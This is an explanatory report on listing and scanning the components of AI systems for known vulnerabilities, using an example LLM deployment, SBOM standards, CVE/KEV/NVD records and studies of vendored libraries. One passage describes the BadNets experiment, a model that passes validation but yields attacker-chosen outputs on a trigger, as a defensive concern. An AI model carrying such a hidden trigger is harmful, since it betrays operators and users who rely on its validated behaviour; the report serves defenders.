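# Vulnerability scanning and traceability for the hardware, software and third-party tools used to build AI systems

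## What has to be checked, and what counts as a vulnerability or a backdoor

Vulnerability scanning compares a system's parts with public records of security flaws. Traceability means being able to tell where each part came from, how its maker built it and which machines now run it. Both practices apply to any computer system, but operators of AI systems need them badly because they make little of what they run. A typical operator buys the chips, installs thousands of free software packages, downloads the model and connects it to services that other firms host. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the joint guidance of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, sorts these parts into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Here, a component is any separately made part of an AI system, whether a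 chip, a firmware image, a driver, a software package, a model file or an outside tool.

This example of an invented deployment is used throughout. A company has downloaded an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It runs the model on its own GPU servers with vLLM, an open-source inference server. Staff applications reach vLLM only through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that checks each caller's key and forwards the request to a model. The model can also call two outside tools: a web-search service that another firm hosts, and a database connector that the company installed from a public package and runs itself.

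### The layers of an AI system

The bottom layer is the hardware: GPUs, processors, network cards and the small controllers that manage each server. Each device has firmware, which is software stored on the device that starts and controls it beneath the operating system. The operating system's kernel and the GPU drivers sit above the firmware, and every program reaches the GPU through them.

A container image packages an application with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any server. Most teams start from a base image, often one that the chip maker NVIDIA publishes in its NGC registry, and add their own packages. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that no single manifest declares everything in the finished image, because its contents come from several stacked images and several package systems.

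The container holds the machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch, which developers use to train models. The example company doesn't train models, but it installs PyTorch because vLLM depends on it. The inference server loads the model and answers requests. The gateway in front of the server holds the keys to every model behind it, and the tool connectors let the model act on other systems, so a flaw at this level can expose much more than one server.

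The model files hold the trained weights, along with a tokenizer that converts text into the units the model processes. Nobody can infer a model's behaviour by reading its weights, whereas a reviewer can work out what a program does from its source code. For hosted services, such as the example's web-search tool, the company has no copy of the software to inspect, and the provider can change it without notice.

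Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured how large such a stack becomes. They chose 48 open-source projects to cover every role from data collection to serving, kept only projects with documented production use, and fixed each at a released version. They then used each language's package manager to find the projects' dependencies. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages that a project names in its own manifest. These resolve to 11,508 transitive packages, most of them included only because another package needs them. The full stack contains about 392 million lines of code, of which 82.6 million belong to the 48 projects and the rest, nearly four-fifths, come from dependencies.

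These figures show the approximate scale. The example company needs only part of that stack, since it does not collect data or train models. But the method undercounts because it did not follow the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, left out third-party code copied into a project's own files, and could not detect GPU drivers that load at run time.

The same study identifies four properties that ordinary software can have and AI systems mostly lack. The authors call these the four gaps.

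- **Verifiability.** An independent party can rebuild some ordinary programs from source and compare the result bit for bit with the published file. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, so the comparison is useless for a model. A matching hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows that the company received the file its publisher released. It reveals nothing about how the publisher trained it.
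- **Versioning.** A package manager can enforce that one library needs a certain version of another. No such tool enforces that a fine-tuning adapter needs the exact base model it was made for, or that a prompt assumes a certain output format. With hosted models the operator may be unable to go back at all. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no earlier version to select.
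- **Observability.** A mismatched library usually crashes. A mismatched model or search index goes on returning plausible answers of lower quality, and dashboards of speed and error rates look normal.
- **Traceability.** A model may descend from several other models and datasets, across several organisations, and no common record links them. When researchers found child sexual abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, nobody could enumerate the models trained on it.

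The gaps affect some parts of the example deployment more than others. Most established methods work on packages, containers and drivers, which have names, versions and makers who publish fixes. The model file has a name and a hash, but little else that would help in checking it.

### Flaws, known vulnerabilities, malicious releases and backdoors

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the shared numbering system for publicly recorded flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness can meet this definition before anyone has noticed it, which is especially important for people checking a system.

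Starlette, a small Python web framework on which both vLLM and LiteLLM are built, contained an accidental flaw, since named BadHost. Under some configurations, the flaw lets an outsider bypass the checks that should restrict access to certain pages and functions. A security expert at X41 D-Sec found it by hand during an audit of vLLM, according to *BADHOST* (2026), an account by OSTIF, which managed the audit. Before the first advisories appeared in May 2026, a scanner had no record of the flaw to check Starlette against, and would have passed every affected server.

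A known vulnerability is a flaw that someone has publicly recorded, usually under a CVE number. One example is CVE-2026-42271, in the LiteLLM gateway. The gateway had two functions for testing a connection to an outside tool before saving it, and both would run whatever command the request contained. Anyone with a valid key, even a low-privilege one, could run commands on the gateway's machine. The record lists the affected versions, so a scanner that has the company's LiteLLM version number can report the problem at once. A report that a specific component has a specific known vulnerability is called a finding.

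A malicious release contains harmful code that an attacker added, rather than a mistake in the product's design. Early in 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM's build pipeline and published a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that installed it. The release had the package's genuine name and a new version number, so an operator who updates promptly would install it.

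An implanted backdoor is hidden access or behaviour that someone deliberately put into a component. The 2017 BadNets experiment, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe, showed that a model can contain one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model that passed standard validation tests but produced results the attacker wanted when an input contained a chosen trigger. Such a model has no faulty line of code that someone could find and patch.

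The categories overlap somewhat. The malicious LiteLLM release contained a backdoor, but it also had a version number, so once someone had noticed it, others could publish a warning that a scanner could use. A scanner has no such warning to use for a backdoor in model weights that nobody has triggered. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, likewise separates flaws in AI toolkits from intentionally embedded backdoors.

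Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisations that assign CVE numbers must not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they may choose to count a legitimate product that an attacker has modified. As a result, only some malicious releases receive CVE numbers.

A scanner for known vulnerabilities therefore finds only what someone has already recorded. If the example company had scanned its gateway against the CVE list on 1 May 2026, the scan would have found neither the LiteLLM flaw nor BadHost, although the vulnerable code for both was already installed. The same scan a month later could have found both, even with no change to the gateway.

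It is hard to measure how many vulnerabilities go unrecorded. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) collected about 2.2 million developer posts about AI projects from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and GitHub, a code-hosting site. A trained classifier marked 312,868 of them as security-related, and the number of such posts grew far faster than the number of formal CVE records. The comparison is loose because a post is not a vulnerability, many posts may describe the same one, and the paper tested the classifier on only 100 hand-labelled examples. The paper also cites earlier research in which disclosure through vulnerability databases took up to 392 days. Even if that delay is extreme, developers clearly discuss many problems well before a scanner can report them.

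### What a CVE record contains, and what CVSS and KEV add

A CVE record usually begins when the person who found a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers for a defined set of products. Many CNAs make the products they cover. The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw has the first right to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, directs another CNA to assign a number. The CNA first reserves the record, then publishes it, and can later reject it if it turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability.

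Every published record must include at least one affected product, a prose description, the type of weakness (or a note that the type is still unclear) and at least one public reference. The CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-42271, is an example. GitHub, acting as the CNA, reserved the number on 26 April 2026 and published the record on 8 May. The record lists LiteLLM versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 as affected, classifies the weakness as command injection, and links to the advisory and the fixed release. The software company Red Hat later added its own AI products that include LiteLLM.

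Under the CVE numbering rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one CVE number. GitHub's entry for BadHost therefore names Starlette as the affected product and does not mention vLLM or LiteLLM, so an operator who has recorded only those two names will find no match. CNAs should also not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so flaws in the example company's in-house code will never appear in the CVE list. Flaws in hosted services can receive numbers, with a special tag, but customers have no version to compare with the record.

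Most records carry a CVSS score, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, what access it needs beforehand and how much harm follows. The LiteLLM flaw scored 8.7, or "high", because an attacker with only a low-privilege key can take full control of the gateway process over the network. Red Hat gave it 8.8 under an older version of the scoring system. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records, adds scores and affected-product data to some of them.

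The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more useful than CVSS for judging how likely an attack is, which CVSS does not measure. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it in the wild, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attacks and attacks on honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract intruders) count as evidence, but scanning for the flaw and researchers' published demonstrations do not.

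The two measures diverge widely for BadHost. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5, "medium", yet CISA added it to KEV on 2 September 2026, 99 days after the CVE record appeared. OSTIF had already objected that the rating in Starlette's advisory severely understated the danger to applications built on Starlette. That danger also depends on what else is installed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai combined BadHost with the LiteLLM flaw and no longer needed a key. The example company's gateway could contain both flaws.

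US federal policy has moved the same way. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that ranks fixes by four factors: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. A flaw's absence from KEV is still weak reassurance, because flaws are listed only after someone has detected an attack and reported it.

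### The order of the work

For the example deployment, the work runs as follows.

1. List every component, with its exact version and supplier, in a machine-readable bill of materials.
2. Match the list against public records of known vulnerabilities, so that each match becomes a finding.
3. Decide which findings must stop the release and which can wait.
4. Check the model files for code that would run when vLLM loads them.
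5. Check where the packages and the two outside tools came from, and whether they are what their makers actually released.
6. Check the chips, firmware and drivers, which a scan of software packages does not cover.
7. Search the code and the model weights for implanted backdoors, for which there may be no public record.
8. Follow up for as long as the system runs, matching the same list against new records as they appear.

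## Listing the components of an AI system

The bill of materials comes first because every later check works from this list of components, and a scanner cannot match a component that is missing from it. When the list covers software, practitioners call it a software bill of materials (SBOM). No single tool can list everything in the example deployment, because a tool that reads source code finds different components from one that inspects a running server.

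### When to make the list

The earliest time to list components is before the build, when a tool can read the manifests and lock files in the source repository. Developers then learn of a bad package before anyone installs it. Lock files list Python packages accurately, but they omit the contents of the base image and anything the build script downloads separately.

A tool can record every file used in a build, including library code that the compiler merges into a larger program without leaving a separate file. This helps most when a team compiles its own software. The example company compiles very little and instead installs wheels, the ready-built archives that most Python packages come in, so its build record lists the wheels' names but not their contents.

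A scan of the finished container image also covers the base image, because the tool reads the operating system's package database and the metadata of each Python package. It misses files that have no package metadata and anything the company keeps outside the image, which in the example means the model weights, the kernel and the GPU driver.

On the running server, commands can report the driver, kernel and firmware versions and the libraries that each process has loaded. They don't show libraries that no process is using at the time, and a file on disk rarely contains evidence of where it came from. The contents of the hosted web-search service cannot be listed at any of the four moments.

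The example company should start its list from the finished image, check the list against its lock files, add the versions that the host reports, and enter the hosted service by hand. It needs a new list for every build and whenever someone replaces the model, which can happen without a build.

### The minimum elements of July 2026

On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner bodies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces a US list from 2021. It creates no legal duty, but it gives buyers a common baseline to write into contracts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, however, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

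The baseline has 17 data fields, ten of them new. Nine describe the list itself: its author, the author's digital signature, its version, its timestamp, the name and version of the tool used to make it, the name and version of its data format, and the generation context. The generation context records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, so a reader knows which gaps to expect.

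The other eight fields describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependency relationship, hash value and hash algorithm. An entry needs at least one identifier that software can look up. A common choice is the package URL, which puts the package system, name and version on one line, as in `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.80.0`. Another is CPE, the product-naming scheme that the NVD uses.

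The change with the largest effect is that CISA and its partners now expect every component to be listed, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 list required only top-level dependencies. They also say that if a newly reported vulnerability affects a component missing from a product's component list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the product is unaffected. If a product used Starlette but its list omitted it, the recipient would wrongly conclude that BadHost did not affect the product.

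If a field is blank, the list's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. A recipient can ask for a library's version if it was withheld, but may have to examine the file if the author doesn't know it. Recipients may treat a list as incomplete when its author withholds essential data.

These elements apply to AI systems but include no AI-specific fields. An author may also leave out files that contain no code, and could interpret this exemption to include model weights.

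### What the G7 document adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had already addressed this in May 2026 with *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The document adds 50 elements, grouped in seven clusters, to the general ones, although the metadata cluster largely repeats the general fields.

| Cluster and number of elements | What a defender can do with it | What suppliers of closed models will probably leave blank |
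|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Judge the list's age and reliability, and trace software derived from other software | Very little |
| System-level properties (9) | Find the outside services that receive data, and decide which to disconnect in an incident | Internal components and the data flows between them |
| Models (13) | Check that the file on the server is the one the producer released, and find systems built on a compromised base model | Weight hash, model size, architecture, training methods and ancestry |
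| Datasets (10) | Find models trained on data that later proves poisoned or illegal | Nearly everything, especially sources and hashes |
| Infrastructure (2) | Match firmware, frameworks and libraries against CVE records | Nearly everything behind the public interface |
| Security properties (4) | Find the security contact, the certifications and any published list of known vulnerabilities | Details of the controls |
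| Key performance indicators (2) | Compare robustness between models, and notice departures from normal service | Unfavourable robustness results |

The right-hand column is a prediction based on suppliers' incentives. Suppliers treat architecture and training data as trade secrets, and a hash of the weights would be of little use to a customer who never receives them. Open-weight models are only partly better documented. The example company can hash its model file and read the architecture from a configuration file, but it may know no more about the training data than a customer of a closed model.

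The dataset cluster would help with a case like the illegal images in LAION-5B, but only if the developers of the affected models had filled it in. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary, while the parallel obligations in the EU AI Act will become binding.

The clusters are also uneven. Models have 13 elements and infrastructure has two, though most established scanning methods apply to frameworks, drivers and firmware. The group considered adding an element for how much a system decides on its own, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise, but left it out. The group also acknowledges that the list does little for security until an organisation connects it to scanning tools and security advisories.

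### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models and datasets

CycloneDX and SPDX are two widely used formats for listing components. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, and the standards body Ecma International has adopted it as ECMA-424. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. CISA advises organisations to accept any format that is widely used and interoperable.

CycloneDX gives models their own component type, `machine-learning-model`. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends treating a model repository as a package and listing its files beneath it. Few model producers number their releases, so the version is usually a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository. A package URL can also point to a single file. If a repository offers several quantised copies of a model, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, a company can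 therefore record exactly which one it runs. Datasets can go inside the model's entry or be listed as separate components.

A pedigree field records the models from which a model was derived, but only as precisely as its author fills it in. The guide's example lists a Meta model as the ancestor of a fine-tuned Llama model but gives no version or commit hash for the ancestor, so a defender could not tell which copy the fine-tuners started from. The format's maintainers acknowledge that they based their model-description fields on an early TensorFlow toolkit, and they plan significant improvements.

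OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* divides its fields into profiles. The Core and Software profiles are mandatory and the AI and Dataset profiles are optional, so a file can conform to SPDX without describing a model's training. Each dataset has its own entry, with its sources, licence, availability and method of updating, and a typed relationship links it to each model trained on it. This structure helps an organisation trace a bad dataset to every affected model.

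The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1, from January 2026, adds profiles for hardware, services, supply chains, operations and safety. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the number of relationship types has grown from 59 to 76, and describes the result as a knowledge graph of the whole supply chain. SPDX (2026) released the candidate for testing only and warned that features might change before the final version.

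CycloneDX is the simpler choice for the example company because its stable version, 1.7, already covers hosted services. A service entry can describe an outside interface's address, its authentication requirements and the data that flows in each direction. Version 2.0, scheduled for autumn 2026, will add two records for AI agents. One covers what an agent may do, including which tools it may call, and the other covers what observers have seen it do.

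### Libraries copied inside Python packages

Neither format helps with a component the tool never finds, and tools often miss vendored libraries, which are copied into a package. Many Python packages need compiled system libraries, such as OpenSSL for encryption. A wheel, which is a prebuilt Python package, should run on almost any Linux machine, so the manylinux specification limits which of the machine's own libraries it may rely on. The auditwheel tool copies the other libraries from the maintainer's build environment into the wheel, renames them and edits the links so that the package loads the copies. Some maintainers do the same with their own scripts.

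A library copied into a Python wheel no longer receives updates from the operating system. If an administrator installs a fixed OpenSSL on the server, the old OpenSSL inside the wheel stays in use until the package's maintainer publishes a new release. Many maintainers also copy from outdated sources. One common build environment, manylinux2014, uses CentOS 7, which stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024.

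*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. About 2% of them (1,878) bundle libraries directly, but those packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies.

Suppose the example company's database connector uses pymssql, a package with more than 35 million downloads a month, to reach a Microsoft SQL Server database. An ordinary component list would include pymssql but not OpenSSL. However, the researchers found that pymssql releases up to 2.3.10 contain a copy of OpenSSL with a known vulnerability, CVE-2023-0464.

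Even after a scanner finds a copy of a library, the version number may not show which vulnerabilities remain in it. Linux distributions often keep an old version of a library and add security fixes to it, a practice called backporting. Debian 9 still ships OpenSSL 1.1.0l, but its eleventh revision of that package contains fixes for 25 CVEs. A scanner that reads only "1.1.0l" would report all 25, so it needs the exact Debian revision to identify the vulnerabilities that remain.

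The researchers' tool, PyXSieve, recovers that information in these steps.

1. It reduces the file name to the library's base name. In the package igraph, for example, `libxml2-3998bec4.so.2.9.1` becomes `libxml2.so`.
2. It computes a hash of the sections that hold the program code and read-only data. Auditwheel edits other parts of the file, so a hash of the whole file would no longer match the original, but these sections stay identical.
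3. It looks up the hash and base name in a database of libraries from past Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat-family packages. The igraph copy matches Red Hat's libxml2 package, revision 2.9.1-6.el7_9.6.
4. If nothing matches, it assumes that the maintainer compiled the library from the original project's source. Compiling the same source twice can produce different files, so a larger database would not solve this. PyXSieve instead loads the library and reads its version, usually by calling the library's own version function. For the FreeType font library inside the package jdk4py, this gives 2.13.3.
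5. The exact package revision or source version then serves as the key for looking up known vulnerabilities.

Each library needs its own rule for reading the version. Among the 50 most frequently vendored libraries, a simple text search could recover the version of only 24%. Another 66% store it in some other form, such as packed integers, and 10% don't store it at all. The researchers had a language model write the rules for less common libraries, and accepted a rule only if it gave the right version on every test file. The model produced rules for 657 of 805 libraries, for a total of $77.

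PyXSieve identified the origin of 73.4% of all vendored copies, and 94.9% of the copies of libraries with at least one CVE. It correctly resolved 216 of the 217 library files in a benchmark. The exception was a copy of Xerces-C, which contains no version information. All the vulnerabilities PyXSieve reported were real matches, compared with at most 32.9% for each of the four rival tools. Their false matches occurred mostly because they ignored backported fixes.

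The benchmark is partly circular because, for 188 of the 217 files, Alexopoulos and colleagues took the correct answer from PyXSieve's own hash matching. The test therefore could not have exposed an error in that step, though identical code is strong evidence of origin. The assumption in step 4 was weaker, and the researchers tested it separately by tracing 97 unmatched files through their maintainers' build scripts. In every case, the maintainers had used the original source and PyXSieve had read the version correctly.

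The team then searched for ten CVEs, each in a different commonly vendored library. It found 39 packages whose latest release contained a vulnerable copy that the package's own Python code could reach, and 312 more that could reach one through a dependency. Maintainers have fixed 54 of the reported cases. Since the search covered only ten CVEs, the true number of affected packages is probably much higher.

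Since September 2025, auditwheel has been able to write a bill of materials for the libraries it copies. The list includes only libraries from operating-system packages, not those the maintainer compiled from source, so it can look complete when it is not. PyXSieve handles only Linux files for x86-64 processors. It works on separate library files, so it misses code that a maintainer compiled directly into a larger module.

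An operator without such a tool can still search the finished image for library files inside the Python package folders. Each file should have its own entry, linked to the package that contains it, even if the version is unknown.

### Hardware and firmware

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists physical parts and the firmware on them. The G7 document covers HBOMs with a single element, which links to an HBOM if one exists. CycloneDX can already describe hardware devices, and version 2.0 will be able to trace their materials back to the mine. The SPDX 3.1 candidate links chips, circuit boards and firmware to the software that runs on them.

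An operator can usually fill in only the upper levels of the list. The example company can record the model, serial number and firmware version of every server, GPU and network card. It cannot list the smaller chips on each board, or the third-party code inside the firmware, unless the manufacturer supplies that information. Even a partial list is useful, since security notices generally include the affected models and firmware versions.

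### Six entries for the example deployment

The entries below show the main fields for one component of each kind. They leave out licences and the fields that describe the list itself. The model entry uses the identifiers that CycloneDX's guide gives for Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba Cloud.

| Component | What the entry contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Package | LiteLLM 1.80.0; producer BerriAI; `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.80.0`; SHA-256 hash of the wheel; depends on Starlette, which has its own entry | Signatures or build records to show that BerriAI built this file from its public source |
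| Vendored library | OpenSSL (`libcrypto`); producer OpenSSL project; hash of the copied file; contained in pymssql 2.3.10 | The version and the operating-system package it came from, both unknown until someone examines the file |
| Container base | NVIDIA PyTorch image, tag `25.10-py3`; producer NVIDIA; `pkg:oci/pytorch` with the image's SHA-256 digest | Libraries in the image that have no package metadata; the GPU driver, which belongs to the host |
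| Model file | `model-00001-of-00008.safetensors` from Qwen-7B; producer Alibaba Cloud; `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B` with commit `abcb6d6` and the file name; SHA-256 hash of the file | The training data and a verifiable account of the training; the other seven weight files and the repository's Python files need their own entries |
| Firmware | Server management controller firmware; producer the server maker; version as the device reports it; server model and serial number | A hash, if the maker publishes none; the third-party code inside the firmware |
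| Hosted service | Web-search service; name of the provider; endpoint address; authentication by API key; data sent: search queries | Software version, hash and components, all of which the provider withholds |

CycloneDX also lets an author mark each part of a list as complete, incomplete or unknown. The company could mark its Python packages as complete after checking them against the lock files. It should mark the vendored libraries, the firmware and the hosted service as incomplete. Otherwise, when the next OpenSSL flaw appears, someone may search the list, find no vulnerable copy and wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

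## Matching components to known vulnerabilities

Most vulnerability scanners compare only the names and versions in the bill of materials with public vulnerability records, without examining the components' code. Their results therefore depend on the accuracy of both the list and the records, and on the rules for comparing them.

### One match worked by hand

The example company's list includes LiteLLM 1.80.0. These steps check that entry against CVE-2026-42271, the flaw that lets anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine.

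1. Identify the component, here by its package URL, `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.80.0`. A scanner that uses CPE names needs the official vendor and product names instead, as in `cpe:2.3:a:litellm:litellm:1.80.0:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`.
2. Fetch every record for that component. The records for `litellm` on PyPI include GitHub's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), the advisory for this flaw.
3. Test the version against the affected range. The advisory gives 1.74.2 as the first vulnerable version and 1.83.7 as the fixed one, so a version *v* is vulnerable if 1.74.2 ≤ *v* < 1.83.7. The scanner compares the numbers from left to right. All three versions begin with 1, and 80 lies between 74 and 83, so 1.80.0 is in the range.
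4. Allow for backported fixes. The `pypi` in the package URL shows that the company installed the PyPI release, so the range applies as it stands. Had the company used a distributor's build, the scanner would need the distributor's own record. For a different LiteLLM flaw, Snyk's *GHSA-r6ph-v2qm-q3c2 Affecting litellm package* (2026) gives the fixed build from the distributor Chainguard as 1.81.3.0-r1. A scanner that drops the "-r1" cannot tell that build from an earlier, vulnerable build of 1.81.3.0.
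5. Report the finding: LiteLLM 1.80.0 has CVE-2026-42271, and version 1.83.7 fixes it. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), the entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, lists two other identifiers for the same flaw, one from GitHub and one from a Python database. The scanner should merge all three into one finding.

Small errors in these steps can reverse the result. A tool that sorted versions as text would put 1.74.12 before 1.74.2 and miss a vulnerable release. The security firm AhnLab's bulletin *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42271)* lists version 1.83.7, at the upper end of the range, as both vulnerable and fixed, which would leave a company unsure whether its upgrade had worked. LiteLLM (2026), in a notice about the same functions, lists the test build v1.83.6-nightly as the first fixed version, but OSV lists that build as vulnerable.

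A match can also fail when a vendor is recorded under different names. MITRE's CVE record, *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), gives the vendor as BerriAI, but the CPE name gives it as `litellm`. A tool that built a CPE name from the producer field in the company's list would search for `berriai:litellm` and find nothing.

OSV's copy of the CVE record describes the vulnerable code as a range of commits in LiteLLM's Git repository and lists the release labels in that range. The labels include v1.80.0-nightly and three development builds of 1.80.0, but not 1.80.0 itself. A scanner that searched the labels for that exact version would therefore miss the match. It needs to check the commit range or follow the link to GitHub's advisory, which names the PyPI package.

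### Which databases hold what

No database covers every layer of the example deployment. The databases differ most in how they identify a component, which determines whether a scanner can find the record.

| Source | What it holds | How it identifies a component |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | One record for each numbered flaw | Vendor and product names that the CNA chooses |
| NVD | A copy of every CVE record, with severity scores and product data added to some | CPE name |
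| GitHub advisories | Flaws in open-source packages, including some without a CVE number | Package system and name |
| OSV | Records from many open-source databases, including GitHub's | Package system and name, or Git commits |
| Vendor and distributor bulletins | Flaws in one supplier's products, with any backported fixes | The supplier's own product names and revision numbers |
| European Vulnerability Database | CVE records combined with other public sources, under EU numbers | Vendor and product names |

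ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the European vulnerability database. Operators can look up flaws there if the US services fail, though it depends heavily on the same CVE records.

The choice of source also affects timing. GitHub published its LiteLLM advisory on 25 April 2026, 13 days before the CVE record appeared, so a scan that used GitHub's advisories could have found the flaw sooner.

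The example company needs GitHub's advisories or OSV for its Python packages, the distributor's records for the operating-system packages in its container image, and the manufacturers' bulletins for its GPU driver and firmware. These sources will sometimes disagree. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists slow updates, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common problems with vulnerability databases.

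### What NIST changed in April 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), the database automatically copies each new CVE record within about an hour, and analysts then add severity scores and the affected product versions, a stage NIST calls enrichment. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every record.

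NIST has been unable to keep up with the number of new CVE records. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. The volume has since grown much further. In mid-September 2026, forecasters expected 96,000 new CVEs for the whole year, which O'Flaherty (2026) attributes largely to AI-assisted research in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the actual count passed 100,000 by mid-November. At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich fewer than half of these in a year.

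Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* sets out:

- flaws in the KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it

Critical software includes operating systems, container environments, web browsers, identity systems and network security products. In specific cases, it also includes the libraries these products need. The list has no category for machine-learning frameworks, inference servers or model gateways, though some of them may qualify through federal use.

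NIST marks every other new record "Not Scheduled". The record stays in the NVD with whatever information the CNA supplied, but NIST sets no date for adding more. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into this status. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will do it as resources allow. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already given one.

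For vulnerability scanning, the missing product data matters more than the missing score. A scanner that matches by CPE name looks for records that list the product. If neither the CNA nor NIST has added a CPE name, the search returns nothing, and the output looks the same as for a product with no flaws. A Python package can still match through its package URL in GitHub's advisories or OSV. Firmware and other hardware components have no package URL, so the change affects them most.

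The LiteLLM flaw did not have this problem. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists the flaw's NVD status as "Analyzed". NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* has no score from NIST and shows GitHub's score of 8.7 instead.

Both agencies have begun work on longer-term repairs. NIST asked the public in August 2026 how it should rebuild the NVD with more automation, and CISA published a framework for more accurate CVE records in September. For now, an operator should find out which databases its scanner uses and whether the scanner can find a record that has no CPE name.

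### Vulnerable versions in AI projects

Matches are common in AI code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code repositories of 52 open-source language models. Of these, 33 had a file that specified package versions, and in 25 of the 33 (75.8%) at least one entry allowed a version with a known vulnerability.

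Fixing an exact version helped only a little. A vulnerable version appeared in 19.8% of entries that named one exact version and in 28.5% of entries that allowed a range. The second figure probably overstates the danger, because a range counts as vulnerable if any version in it is, while an installer usually picks the newest version the range permits. But a project that fixes a vulnerable version keeps using it until someone changes the entry. The repository for the code model StarCoder, for instance, specified exact versions of `tqdm` and `transformers` that both had known flaws.

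These repositories contain code that accompanies a model, and many are not running services. Liu and colleagues also did not check whether each project used the vulnerable code, so their figures measure how often a scanner would report a vulnerability, not how often an attacker could exploit it.

Flaws in the study had existed for a median of 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. An AI system may therefore pass a scan even though its packages have contained flaws for years. The median is long partly because of three large packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, which account for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities in the newer study.

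### How many findings are real

Even when a version match is correct, the flaw may be unable to harm the system because the application never uses the faulty part of the package. A flaw is called reachable if the running application can execute the vulnerable code.

In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) tested the whole process on 2,414 open-source repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. They first compared the component lists produced by two popular tools, Syft and Trivy. Given the same lock files, the tools produced identical lists that matched the lock files completely. This shows that the tools read lock files accurately, but not that a lock file covers everything on a server. The study also left out vendored libraries.

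Lists made without lock files were much worse. OpenAI's gym, a library for reinforcement learning, lists 15 dependencies in an ordinary Python requirements file. Syft and Trivy each found only the five that had an exact version. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools found 32 components, including the transitive dependencies. But creating lock files for existing Python projects can take manual work. The researchers' automated script succeeded for only 42 of the 220 projects that lacked a lock file, mainly because Python has many competing build tools.

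The team then ran two scanners, Grype and Trivy, on the accurate lists. Each reported more than 5,500 vulnerabilities. The researchers manually checked 113 findings from a sample of 16 repositories, four for each language. They confirmed only nine, so 92.0% were false positives.

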